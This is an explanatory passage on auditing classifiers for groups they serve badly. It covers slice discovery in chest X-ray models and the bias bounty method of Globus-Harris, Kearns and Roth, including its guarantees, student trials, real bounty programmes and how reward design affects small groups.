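- *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures that share as well as precision.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If that variation causes errors, the network's own embedding may not contain the information needed to find them. Developers can't rely on their records to find these errors instead, because failures in medical imaging often don't correspond to what those records contain, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026).

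A proposed slice is only a hypothesis, because the method selected its members partly for the model's errors on them, and their error rate therefore overstates the problem. To test it, an auditor should describe the group in words, collect new examples that fit the description, and measure the error rate on those. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that most earlier studies in which people described slices never checked whether the model did worse on the groups described.

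### Letting outsiders submit groups

A bias bounty rewards outsiders for finding groups that a model serves badly, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. In the version by Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, a participant submits a rule *g* that picks out a group and a model *h* that does better on it. The current model *f* then becomes

new *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) if *x* is in *g*, and the old *f*(*x*) otherwise.

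This is the same kind of list that Tosh and Hsu use for multi-group learning, but nobody has to specify the groups beforehand. Requiring a better model separates failures that someone can fix from groups such as "blurry images", on which every model may do badly. The organiser accepts a submission if, on data that participants can't see,

share of people in *g* × (error of *f* in *g* − error of *h* in *g*)

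is large enough. This product is also the drop in the overall error rate. Four of the updates by one team of students show how it works:

| Group | Share of people | Error before | Error after | Drop in overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 52.4% | 28.7% | 17.3% | 5.9 points |
| Women | 47.6% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 5.1 points |
| General office clerks | 1.2% | 21.4% | 18.4% | 0.03 points |
| People selected by a model of the errors | 0.09% | 56% | 32% | 0.02 points |

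An update for one group could harm an earlier group that shares some of its members. Suppose young people's error is 10% after their own update, and a later update for office clerks raises it to 13%. The system keeps every earlier version of the model, so it can add a rule at the top of the list that sends young people back to the version with 10% error. The rule changes nothing for anyone else, so the overall error falls again. If the rule harms the clerks, the system looks for a repair for them too. Each accepted change lowers the overall error, as in multi-group learning, so the repairs eventually end.

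The resulting guarantee is that, with high probability, a submitted group's error never exceeds the lowest it has had under any earlier version by more than

ε / the group's share of the population,

where ε is the precision of the acceptance test. If ε is 0.001, the error of a group with 10% of the population can rise by at most 1 point, but that of a group with 1% can rise by 10. Groups that nobody has submitted have no protection at all. In a test on income data from Oregon, the error for Native people rose when the researchers added updates for young and middle-aged people, before Native people had an update of their own.

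The proof's formula also requires about 1.3 billion held-back records for an ε of 0.01, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence. Real trials use far fewer, so their results matter more than the guarantee.

The order of submissions can also affect a group's error. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth added the same 11 demographic groups to a model of employment in New York in two different orders. The final overall error differed by only 0.04 points, but the error for Black people differed by 6.5 points.

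### What happened when people tried it

A class of 83 students tested the method in 2022, and the teams that combined their own judgement with automated searches did best. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, larger trial in which 45 teams of students tried to improve a shared model that predicted income. After a month, only 11 teams had had an update accepted. Excluding one team that flooded the system with automated submissions, updates for groups that students chose by hand succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 13.6% for groups found automatically. The final shared model beat every team's own model, but its error was only about 0.01% lower than the best team's.

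These trials suggest that people contribute something that automated searches miss. The participants were students working with tidy census data, so the trials don't show how the method would work for people harmed by a real system. A bounty also can't fix a data set that lacks typical members of a group or the features that would predict their outcomes. If a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, that is at least evidence that the organisation needs better data.

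Real bias bounties have relied on prizes and, in some cases, human judges instead of automatic repairs. Kucenko and colleagues searched for them in late 2024 and found five programmes, all run by American organisations, with prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000 where the amount was fixed. Twitter was the only company that had opened its own AI tool to such a test, in 2021, after partly withdrawing the tool. Most winners had technical backgrounds, even in contests open to everyone.

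The way organisers calculate rewards can also steer participants away from small groups. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people. Kucenko and colleagues report that critics said this would discourage anyone from looking for harms to trans people, for example. Paying in proportion to the drop in overall error has the same effect. In the table above, the update for men would earn about 270 times as much as the update for the last group, although the last group's error fell by more than twice as many points. An organiser who wants to find neglected minorities would have to pay more for improvements in small groups and collect enough data to check that those improvements are real.
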